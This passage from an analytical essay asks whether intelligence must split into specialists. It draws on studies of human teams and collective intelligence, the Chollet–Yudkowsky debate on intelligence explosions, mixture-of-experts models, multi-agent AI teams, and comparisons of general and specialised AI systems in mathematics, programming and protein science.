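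Inventors do not study longer in fields that have more to learn. The average age at first invention was 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, from furniture to organic chemistry. Fields with more accumulated knowledge had larger teams and narrower experts. Jones argues that fewer people would enter a field that demanded more years of study without offering a better income, so people in every field study for about the same time and adjust how much of the field they cover.

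The late start also affects the most important discoveries. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2005) found that innovators at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas eight years later in life than those at its start, and did not make up for it by producing more after early middle age.

Scientific papers show the same trend towards teams. The average number of authors on a paper in science or engineering rose from 1.9 to 3.5 between 1955 and 2000. In the social sciences, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 17.5 to 51.5 per cent over the same period. Even in mathematics, which needs little equipment, that share rose from 19 to 57 per cent, so the cost of laboratories cannot be the whole explanation. Cheaper communication may be part of it, as Becker and Murphy's model would predict. The humanities are an exception, with single authors still writing over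 90 per cent of papers.

Papers by teams also have more influence, at least as measured by citations. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many citations as papers by single authors in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. By 2000 they were also 6.3 times as likely to receive at least 1,000 citations. This does not prove that teamwork improves a scientist's ideas, because promising projects may attract more people.

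Jones thinks that the burden of knowledge helps explain why productivity growth did not accelerate in the twentieth century despite an enormous increase in the number of researchers. In his model, each researcher contributes less as the burden grows, and a growing population of researchers makes up the difference. This is the best evidence from society that specialisation accompanies diminishing returns. But even without accelerating, growth of 2 per cent a year doubles productivity in 35 years. Diminishing returns could also arise because researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so that later ones take more work even for someone who already knows everything in the field.

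### General ability in groups

A group might have only a collection of separate abilities, or it might have something like general intelligence of its own. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010) by giving groups the equivalent of an IQ test. They divided 699 people into 192 groups of two to five, which did tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources.

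Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in their first study and 44 per cent in their second. In the first study, it also predicted how well a group played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52.

Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at judging people's feelings from photographs of their eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few members did most of the talking. If these results are right, a group's general ability depends partly on how its members exchange information.

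Crede and Howardson (2017) re-examined the evidence in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and challenged the single factor. In their reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) describe the objection as being that there was not yet enough evidence to conclude that such a factor exists.

Rowe, Hattie and Munro, in *High-performing teams* (2024), gave similar tests to 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. The two factors resembled a distinction psychologists often make in individual intelligence, between solving unfamiliar problems and using what one has already learned. Rowe and colleagues also cite work by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. On that evidence, c would mostly reflect the intelligence of individual members.

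A later analysis by Woolley's collaborators combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a general factor that explained 44 per cent of the variation. Rowe and colleagues point out that it included only the collaborators' own studies, though most other published research disagreed with their findings. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) have since proposed a more complicated, hierarchical model in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. In their own analysis of 1,356 groups, this model explained the results better than the alternatives.

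The number of factors is therefore still in dispute. There is stronger evidence that groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others, though the average correlation between tasks is only about 0.27. This suggests that people who communicate only through conversation can still be better or worse, as a group, at a range of tasks. But the experiments were short and used small groups whose members were not chosen for different expertise, so they provide little evidence about whether a thousand specialists can share what they know.

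### Social organisation and earlier leaps in intelligence

In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of collective thinking, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language then let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy created institutions that could coordinate people for longer than any of their members could.

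Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts but did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy as a whole, so in their view the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from a society of people and AI agents that grows "like a city", and consider the idea of one enormous mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong".

The history is a good reason to take social organisation seriously, but it doesn't show that individual minds were unimportant. The primate example suggests that they mattered, since the usual evidence linking group size to intelligence is that primates in larger groups have larger brains relative to their bodies. Chimpanzees also live in groups but have not developed writing or law, and language, though a social invention, needed a brain capable of learning it.

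Human history also can't show which route is better for a designer who can choose between them. For the past several thousand years people have had no way to enlarge their brains, so organisation, tools and education have been their only ways to become more capable. An AI developer can build a larger model, make many copies of it or do both. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas themselves describe agents that make copies of themselves, give the copies different parts of a task and then combine the results.

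Their argument does not imply a limit on intelligence either. They expect intelligence to keep growing in the form of a society, which they call an intelligence explosion. They agree with Good that intelligence can keep growing but disagree about what will grow.

### Civilisation as the thing that improves itself

Chollet uses the same history to argue that there will be no explosion. In the passages of his essay that MIRI quotes, he says that no individual will create superhuman AI, because it will take a whole civilisation with its books, computers and centuries of accumulated work. He says those AIs could not design AI greater than themselves either: "No, no more than any of us can." They would contribute to civilisation, which would continue to improve AI as it does now. He holds that this loop of improvement has long produced only linear progress, because bottlenecks appear elsewhere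 whenever one part improves. He gives the example of science, where researchers train for longer and work in narrower fields as knowledge expands.

Yudkowsky replies that a task that requires a human civilisation need not require a civilisation of AIs. People built up their knowledge of Go over many generations. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and became far better than any person after playing against itself for three days. He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, guided by four chess masters. The thousands should have won if adding brains were enough. Yudkowsky blames their loss on human speech, which is so slow that it connects brains very poorly.

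AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can replace the accumulated knowledge of a whole community in one field. But a computer can play millions of games of Go quickly and determine the winner of each with certainty, while a medical researcher may have to wait years to learn whether a drug works. AlphaGo Zero also learned to play Go, not to design better programs for learning Go. The team that built it drew on decades of other people's research, as Chollet would expect.

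The chess game has a similar limitation, because one chess move is hard to divide among thousands of people. Kasparov could not have built the computers used to play the game. A single mind has the advantage when all the relevant information fits in one head, but a group does better when the work divides into parts that people can do mostly independently.

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, and who can use computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. Their progress might be only 50 times faster, since they would have to settle for smaller AI experiments that finish sooner and use less computing power. This bottleneck is large, but it does not make progress linear. He also objects to Chollet's claim that smarter parts are harder to coordinate, because the same reasoning would imply that people cannot be much more intelligent than chimpanzees.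 Anyone who uses this reasoning has to explain why coordination becomes a barrier just above the human level.

Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of world economic output as evidence about the pace of progress. He broadly agrees with Chollet that science has not been speeding up recently, but blames the way people organise it. Jones's work supports a position between the two. Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, which contradicts Chollet, but sustaining it has taken more and more researchers, which fits his claim about bottlenecks.

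Chollet is right that civilisation has done most of the improving so far, but this does not rule out AI taking over a large part of the work. Yudkowsky also says that it matters little whether the improving system is one agent or a hundred, as long as its behaviour looks coherent from the outside.

### Which human limits apply to AI

People specialise largely because they learn slowly, have short lives and cannot copy what they know into another person's head. Jones's theory centres on the last of these reasons. Knowledge cannot be handed over in a day, as ownership of a factory can, because each new researcher starts life knowing almost nothing and has to learn it.

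| Why people specialise | Whether it holds for AI |
| --- | --- |
| Working lives are short | No. A model does not age, though its knowledge becomes out of date. |
| Learning is slow | Partly. Training takes a great deal of time and computing, but developers can do it once for all copies. |
| One person cannot copy another's knowledge | No. A copy of a model has everything the original learned. |
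| One mind can hold only so much | Yes, but developers can build larger models. |
| Some facts are available only on the spot | Yes, where sending them is too slow or too expensive. |

Suppose there are 100 trades and each takes five years to learn. Someone who studied for 40 years would learn eight and have no time left to practise any. If 100 people learn one trade each, they cover all the trades with a total of 500 years of study. Teaching every trade to all 100 people would take 50,000 years. If an AI model learns all 100 trades, its developers can make 100 copies that each know all of them, with no further study.

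This removes much of the reason Becker and Murphy give for specialising, which is that a larger team is more productive because each worker has fewer skills to learn. They note that if team size didn't affect what each worker could produce, but larger teams still cost more to coordinate, the best team would have one member. For AI, that would mean many copies, each doing whole jobs by itself.

If two copies of a model learn different things after they separate, combining their knowledge is harder than duplicating either one. DiLoCo trains copies separately for hundreds of steps at a time but merges them before they diverge too much. Developers can also collect what all the copies recorded and train the next model on it. Delay and limited storage would still matter, as they did for the copies on Earth and Mars.

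Copies of an AI that kept the same aims would also be easier to coordinate than people, who may shirk or hold out for a larger share when their interests conflict. Becker and Murphy suggest that traditional families could divide their work so extensively because relatives care about one another. The copies would have a similar advantage and would also understand one another's methods, but delays and misunderstandings would remain.

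Human society is weak evidence that an AI must divide into specialised parts, because people divide their knowledge largely for reasons that do not apply when knowledge can be copied. It is even weaker evidence that intelligence must stop improving itself at some point. Each person now knows a smaller share of what their society knows, and countries and companies pursue conflicting aims, yet the range of problems that people can solve has continued to grow.

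Jones's research gives some reason to expect later improvements to take more effort. In his model, progress continues because the number of researchers keeps growing. The number of AI researchers could grow much faster than any human population, as fast as people or machines can build computers to run them. Each new copy would also start at the frontier of knowledge instead of spending decades getting there. But if discoveries are becoming harder to make, as well as requiring more training, each one will take even AI researchers more and more effort.

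## Specialisation inside AI models and among AI agents

AI systems are easier to test for specialisation than societies or brains. Researchers can record which parts of a model process which text, and they can give the same task to one AI agent and to a team. They can't rerun history with an undivided society or rewire a brain to see whether it still specialises.

### Experts inside one model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In a "dense" model, every token goes through the same large block of artificial neurons in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller blocks there instead, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe how such a layer works:

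1. A small network called the router gives every expert a score for the token x.
2. The layer selects the few experts with the highest scores.
3. It turns the scores into weights gᵢ(x), with a weight of zero for every expert it did not select.
4. Each selected expert computes an output Eᵢ(x), and the layer's output is the weighted sum y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x).

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer selects the top two. A common weighting method gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x). Real models have many more experts. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 out of 128, separately for every token in every layer. The main purpose of selecting only some experts is to reduce computation. OLMoE, a smaller open model, has 7 billion adjustable numbers but uses only about 1 billion of them on any one token.

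The router and the experts learn together, so any division of labour usually comes from training rather than from developers assigning subjects. Some researchers have reported experts for broad topics such as biology or code, while others have found that experts respond mostly to particular words or to syntax.

Herbst and colleagues found that experts specialise in tasks much narrower than a topic. For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 passages in which that expert contributed most and asked it to describe the expert's role in one sentence. One expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, another continues phrases after "and" or "or", and another completes jargon from role-playing games, such as "Damage Reduction". A second language model then used the descriptions to pick out passages that activated each expert, and it scored above 0.8 out of 1 for most experts.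 But the descriptions are based on the passages in which each expert was most active, so they may miss much of what it does in other text.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found far less division. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, into nine fields and listed the experts that each field used most. When any two fields' lists were combined, an average of about 87 per cent of the experts appeared on both, in each of three models. A small "standing committee" of experts did most of the processing in every field. It seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while other experts supplied knowledge of particular subjects. The overlap may be exaggerated, because Wang and colleagues normally recorded the router's choices only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end alike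 whatever their subject.

The two findings are easier to reconcile at the level of single neurons. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined six models. For each kind of text, such as medicine, code or Chinese, they picked the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. Format also affected the overlap, which was only 35 per cent when two samples covered the same subject but one was multiple-choice and the other was free writing. This is another reason not to judge specialisation from an exam alone.

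The models do specialise by subject, but the divisions between subjects don't match the divisions between experts that their engineers built. The neurons for one subject are spread unevenly across experts that also serve other subjects. For a typical subject, 13 to 23 per cent of the experts held 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons important to that subject alone, and the router sent those experts more text on the subject.

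Zhou and colleagues also tracked this division of labour during the training of three families of open models. The ranking of neurons by importance kept changing during the main phase of training, even when the ranking of whole experts looked stable. The neuron ranking hardly changed in the later phase, when developers fine-tune the model's behaviour. A finished model therefore has a fairly fixed set of specialised parts, although developers can train it further or train a new one.

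### Models built without experts

Dense models seem to separate different kinds of work less than mixture-of-experts models do. Herbst and colleagues tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, measuring how well a single neuron's activity showed whether a concept was present. In mixture-of-experts models one neuron was often nearly enough, but in dense models the information was usually spread over many. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, did better on this measure than a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many adjustable numbers on each token. The models that used the smallest share of their experts at a time did best. Béna and Goodman's small networks behaved similarly, specialising only when the links between them were scarce.

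The comparison favours the mixture models, though. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues picked the model's best expert and tested it only on tokens that the router had already sent there. They also looked for specialised neurons, so they would have missed a module made of many neurons that each do several jobs. The result is good evidence that dense models are less neatly organised, but not that they have no modules.

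Specialisation does little to divide either kind of model. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model processes single tokens in one layer and can't solve a problem by itself, so it is not a sub-intelligence. All the experts add their outputs to the same running representation of the text, which every later layer can use, and training adjusts them together to improve the same final output.

### Negative transfer

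Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, a problem called negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues explain that this happens when tasks compete for the same capacity or push the network's adjustable numbers in opposite directions.

A network with one adjustable number, w, shows how two tasks can conflict. Suppose its error on task A is (w − 1)² and its error on task B is (w − 3)². Training on one task alone brings that task's error to zero, at w = 1 for A or w = 3 for B. If the network trains equally on both, it settles at w = 2 and has an error of 1 on each. With a second adjustable number and a way to tell the tasks apart, it could do both perfectly.

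A given set of tasks should therefore interfere less in a larger network, which has more room to keep conflicting ones apart. In 2019 Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook found evidence for this when they trained models on up to 100 languages. At a fixed model size, adding languages at first helped those with little training text, but after a point it made the model worse overall. Making the model larger reduced the harm. Negative transfer may still persist as models grow, because developers also give larger models more to learn.

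Goldfeder and colleagues see the routing of tokens to experts as an acknowledgement that uniform, shared parameters cannot do everything well. But developers also have reason to use routing because it reduces the computation needed to run a large model. And if Wang and colleagues are even roughly right about the standing committee, models that could handle different subjects with separate experts still do much of their work with shared parts.

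### Several voices in one model

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this working resembles a conversation between people with different views, and that the resemblance helps explain why the models reason well.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other areas to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models that answer with less deliberation. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation in the models' written reasoning. The table compares each reasoning model with the most closely related ordinary model, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the text.

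| Behaviour in the working | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks a question and answers it | +35 points | +46 points |
| Shifts to another perspective | +21 points | +38 points |
| Reconciles conflicting views | +19 points | +34 points |

The figures are percentage-point differences in how often the behaviour appeared. The researchers also used Gemini to describe the personality and expertise of each voice it detected, and its descriptions varied more for the reasoning models' voices. To check Gemini's accuracy, they gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86).

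To test whether conversation improves reasoning, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent when the researchers strengthened the pattern and fell to 23.8 per cent when they suppressed it.

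In a separate experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same game and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its reasoning began to include self-questioning and conflicting views, though neither was rewarded. Giving a model examples of dialogue before this training also helped. After 150 steps, a version of Llama-3.2-3B first given dialogues reached 40 per cent accuracy, compared with about 18 per cent for one first given monologues on the same problems. The Qwen model trained without dialogues eventually caught up with the version given them.

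*Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, which shares two authors with this study, goes further, saying that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks. That claim is too strong. The experiments that altered models used small models and tested them mostly on a single arithmetic game. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a non-conversational one, so most of the gain came from something specific to surprise. The altered model also checked its results much more often, but a person working alone does that too, so it doesn't show that the model had divided into separate voices.

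A more basic objection to calling this a society is that all the voices come from the same set of adjustable numbers, and each can draw on everything the others have written. None has information that the rest lack, so none is a sub-intelligence. Similarly, a novelist who writes an argument between a priest and a doctor has to know enough to write both parts. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the model's working is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

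Either way, a model can get some of the benefits of disagreement without dividing into parts that know different things, so the answer makes little difference to premise 2. If anything, the study is evidence that one mind can do part of what a group does.

### What teams of agents gain and lose

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a web browser. Agents in a team share a goal and exchange messages. Unlike the voices in a single model's reasoning, they can have different information, because each has only its own instructions, its own results and the messages it receives.

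Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a team in which a lead agent plans the research, sends subagents to search different parts of the question at the same time, and combines what they report. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one item at a time, and failed.

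A subagent in this system briefly becomes a sub-intelligence, since it reads pages that the lead agent never sees and returns only a summary. Poor coordination wasted effort in early versions, which started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic reduced such problems by having the lead agent give each subagent a goal, a format for its report and clear boundaries.

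Much of the gain from teams of agents may come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work. Anthropic found that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Teams make it easier to use more tokens because each agent has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

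In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT tried to separate the two effects by giving a single agent and four kinds of team equal computing budgets. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In the second, a lead agent directed the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a lead agent with debate. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all.

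| Task | Single agent's success | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The last two columns show changes relative to the single agent, so +81 per cent in financial analysis means that success rose from 35 to 63 per cent. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 per cent.

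The transcripts help explain the extremes. In the game Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial analysis, one agent could read news about a merger while another read the company's official filings and a third assessed its operations. Those jobs hardly depend on one another until someone combines the results.

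Coordination added many turns. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for a team with a lead agent and 44.3 for a team that combined a lead agent with discussion among equals. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a curve in which doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. Premise 2 predicts that turns will grow faster than team size in this way. But the curve combines different kinds of team, so it partly reflects how the agents were organised.

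Teams of agents that never checked one another's work did worst overall, succeeding on 37 per cent of tasks against 47 per cent for single agents. The paper reports that such teams amplify errors 17.2 times, but that figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

### When a larger team stops helping

Adding agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This was the study's most statistically robust finding, but there were exceptions. In office work, for example, a single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and agents that debated as equals did slightly better.

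If the pattern holds, better models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks, much as Béna and Goodman's larger networks specialised less. Harder tasks may still need teams.

The best team size was small in these experiments. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents debated as equals. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. This resembles the best team size in Becker and Murphy's model of human work, although tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the result.

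These numbers are not general limits, because newer models have since surpassed all those in the Google study and the agents had an average of only 4,800 tokens per attempt. A team with so few tokens soon uses many of them on messages.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used a far larger team to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, all running on an unreleased model, proved in 88 hours that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form a computer could check.

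OpenAI ran the 10,000 agents as one of several groups, and agents could communicate within their own group. It asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that went on to find the proof.

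The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem and sent 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents did all the work, each sent about three messages an hour on average and produced around 48,000 tokens per message. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged a direct message. The agents therefore seem to have worked mostly alone, though OpenAI does not describe how they organised their communication.

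The problem suited a large effort because separate groups could pursue different approaches without waiting for one another. A computer could also check the final proof, so only one group had to succeed. A project in which every choice affects all the others would be much harder to divide among 10,000 agents.

The run shows that a team can be useful at more than a thousand times the size that worked best in the smaller studies, but not how much the division of labour contributed. OpenAI does not report a comparison with one agent, or with 100 agents, given the same number of tokens. OpenAI also used a much stronger model than any it had released, and switched to a further trained version during the run.

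The agents also relied on human knowledge and direction. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved the agents and decided when groups should share ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours about work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, and the parties dispute how much that work influenced the result. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

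### Copies with different roles

Agents in most of these teams can swap roles at once, unlike a surgeon and a welder. The agents in OpenAI's groups ran on the same model and differed mainly in their instructions and in what they had read or worked out since the start. An agent looking for a proof that fluids stay smooth could switch to trying to prove the opposite as soon as it received a new prompt. Anthropic's team used two models of different sizes, but both were general models.

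The self-copying agents in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* would go much further. Any copy could make copies of its own to handle its part of the problem, and the whole structure "collapses when the problem resolves", so the society could become a single agent again at the end of each task.

This weakens premise 2, because having to divide a task does not mean having to divide the mind permanently. In the Minecraft experiments, the overhead of coordination was large enough to make teams perform much worse than single agents. But when the overhead is too large, a developer can use fewer agents. The agents need not end up working alone, because each can do the whole range of work.

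Agents' roles are easier to undo than differences in what they know. A context window in Anthropic's research system held 200,000 tokens, so the output from the Navier–Stokes work would have filled about 650,000 windows. No single agent could read it all. It would have to rely on summaries, which might leave out a failed attempt that later turned out to matter. Developers can train the next model on the full record, but that takes time and may not preserve every detail. Large teams therefore do lose information, as premise 2 predicts, although much of the loss is temporary.

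Division would last longer if developers trained each agent on its own work for months, so that the agents differed in their abilities as well as their notes. Developers would have a reason to do this if teams of different models outperformed teams of copies. Kim, Gu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a lead agent scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Those that debated as equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. However, the test used general models of different strengths and from different companies, not models trained for different specialties.

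## Whether general or specialised AI systems perform better

Developers have a reason to train AI agents for different specialties only if specialists do their own work better than a general model would. Premise 1 implies that they do, and premise 3 implies that a general model can't close the gap by getting better at other things. Researchers have built both kinds of system for mathematics, programming and protein science, so we can compare their performance.

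In these comparisons, a general model is a single model that handles a wide range of tasks. It may still have had a lot of training on the task being compared and may use specialised tools.

### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems over two days, worth 42 points in total. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. The two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They needed up to three days for some problems, while students get four and a half hours a day.

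At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, earning 35 points, a gold-level score. Both were general language models. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit, and OpenAI's model used no tools. Google had given its model extra training on mathematical reasoning and included some general hints about Olympiad problems in its instructions.

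Specialised systems had improved too. Aristotle, which was built by the company Harmonic and writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. The general models therefore only matched the best specialised system. Even a tie is some evidence against premise 1, though, because the general models could also do unrelated tasks, such as translating a letter or explaining a tax form.

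General models have since been used for research. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra set records on a range of mathematics and science tests, and the same model wrote the computer-checkable version of the Navier–Stokes proof. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the former physicist Matt von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to calculate, to very high precision, how particles scatter in a simplified theory from his old field. He wanted a problem that was hard because it needed so much computation, since nobody can tell in advance how hard a new idea will be to find. Claude, Anthropic's general model, completed the calculation within about a month.

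None of this has made Lean obsolete. It is a narrow program that checks proofs, and general models use it for that.

### Programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides the cleanest comparison, because the specialist began as a copy of a general model. OpenAI took o1, its general reasoning model, trained it further on hard programming problems and built a method for choosing among its answers. The resulting system, o1-ioi, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students.

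For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. The system then ranked the groups, partly with a learned scoring function, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

OpenAI also simulated contests on the website Codeforces, which rates programmers much as chess federations rate players.

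| System | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors it beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1, general | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full selection method | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, later general model | 2724 | 99.8% |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points. Under the rating formula, a contestant with a lead that large should finish ahead about 96 per cent of the time. Most of the gain came from the selection method rather than the extra training. But o3, the next general model, then beat the specialised version of o1 by 510 points without a human-designed selection method.

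The contest results have the same pattern. In the live competition, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. It would have averaged 156 if its 50 submissions per problem had been chosen at random. o3, which OpenAI later tried on the same problems, scored 396, above the gold threshold of about 360. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 of o3's answers to each problem and simply submitted the 50 on which it had done the most computation.

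During training, o3 also learned to check its work. It would write a slow but simple program for the same problem and compare the answers with those of its fast one. This checking replaced part of what engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi.

The comparison shows that a specialist's lead can be short when general models are improving quickly. It doesn't show that being general made o3 better at contests, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, and a contest-tuned version of o3 might have done better still. o3 also improved on o1 outside contests, solving 22.8 percentage points more of a set of 500 real software problems, again with no specialised strategy.

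Hand-built methods still help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one much like OpenAI's to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general model anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised model, became known for predicting that shape from the chain. GPT-6's results from November 2026 are for a different problem, designing new proteins to do particular jobs, so the two models are not direct competitors.

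AlphaFold 3, a specialised system, is still well ahead of general AI agents at predicting protein shapes. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 general coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on proteins from a recent prediction contest. The agents could write programs but could not use other neural networks. Scores ranged from 0 to 100 according to how closely the predicted shape matched the real one. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 when it could search databases of known proteins and 24.1 when it couldn't. With the databases, agents scored close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that resembled one of known structure, but less than half as high as AlphaFold 3 when the search found no match.

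The agents seem to rely heavily on proteins whose structures someone has already solved. Ouyang argues for this interpretation in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, based on tests of an earlier Claude model.

In design, the specialist to beat is RFdiffusion, which proposes shapes for new proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that GPT-6 models can do this with reasoning and ordinary code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), gives the laboratory results:

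| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The second and third tasks start from antibodies that already work, which helps to explain their higher success rates. Only the first task tests design from scratch. In that task, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected candidates for laboratory testing. The original RFdiffusion paper reported a success rate of 19 per cent. RFdiffusion also relied on other specialised models for sequences and screening, so GPT-6.2 replaced it in one step of an established process and probably did that step somewhat worse. The targets were different, so the gap between 11 and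 19 per cent is only a rough measure of the difference in performance.

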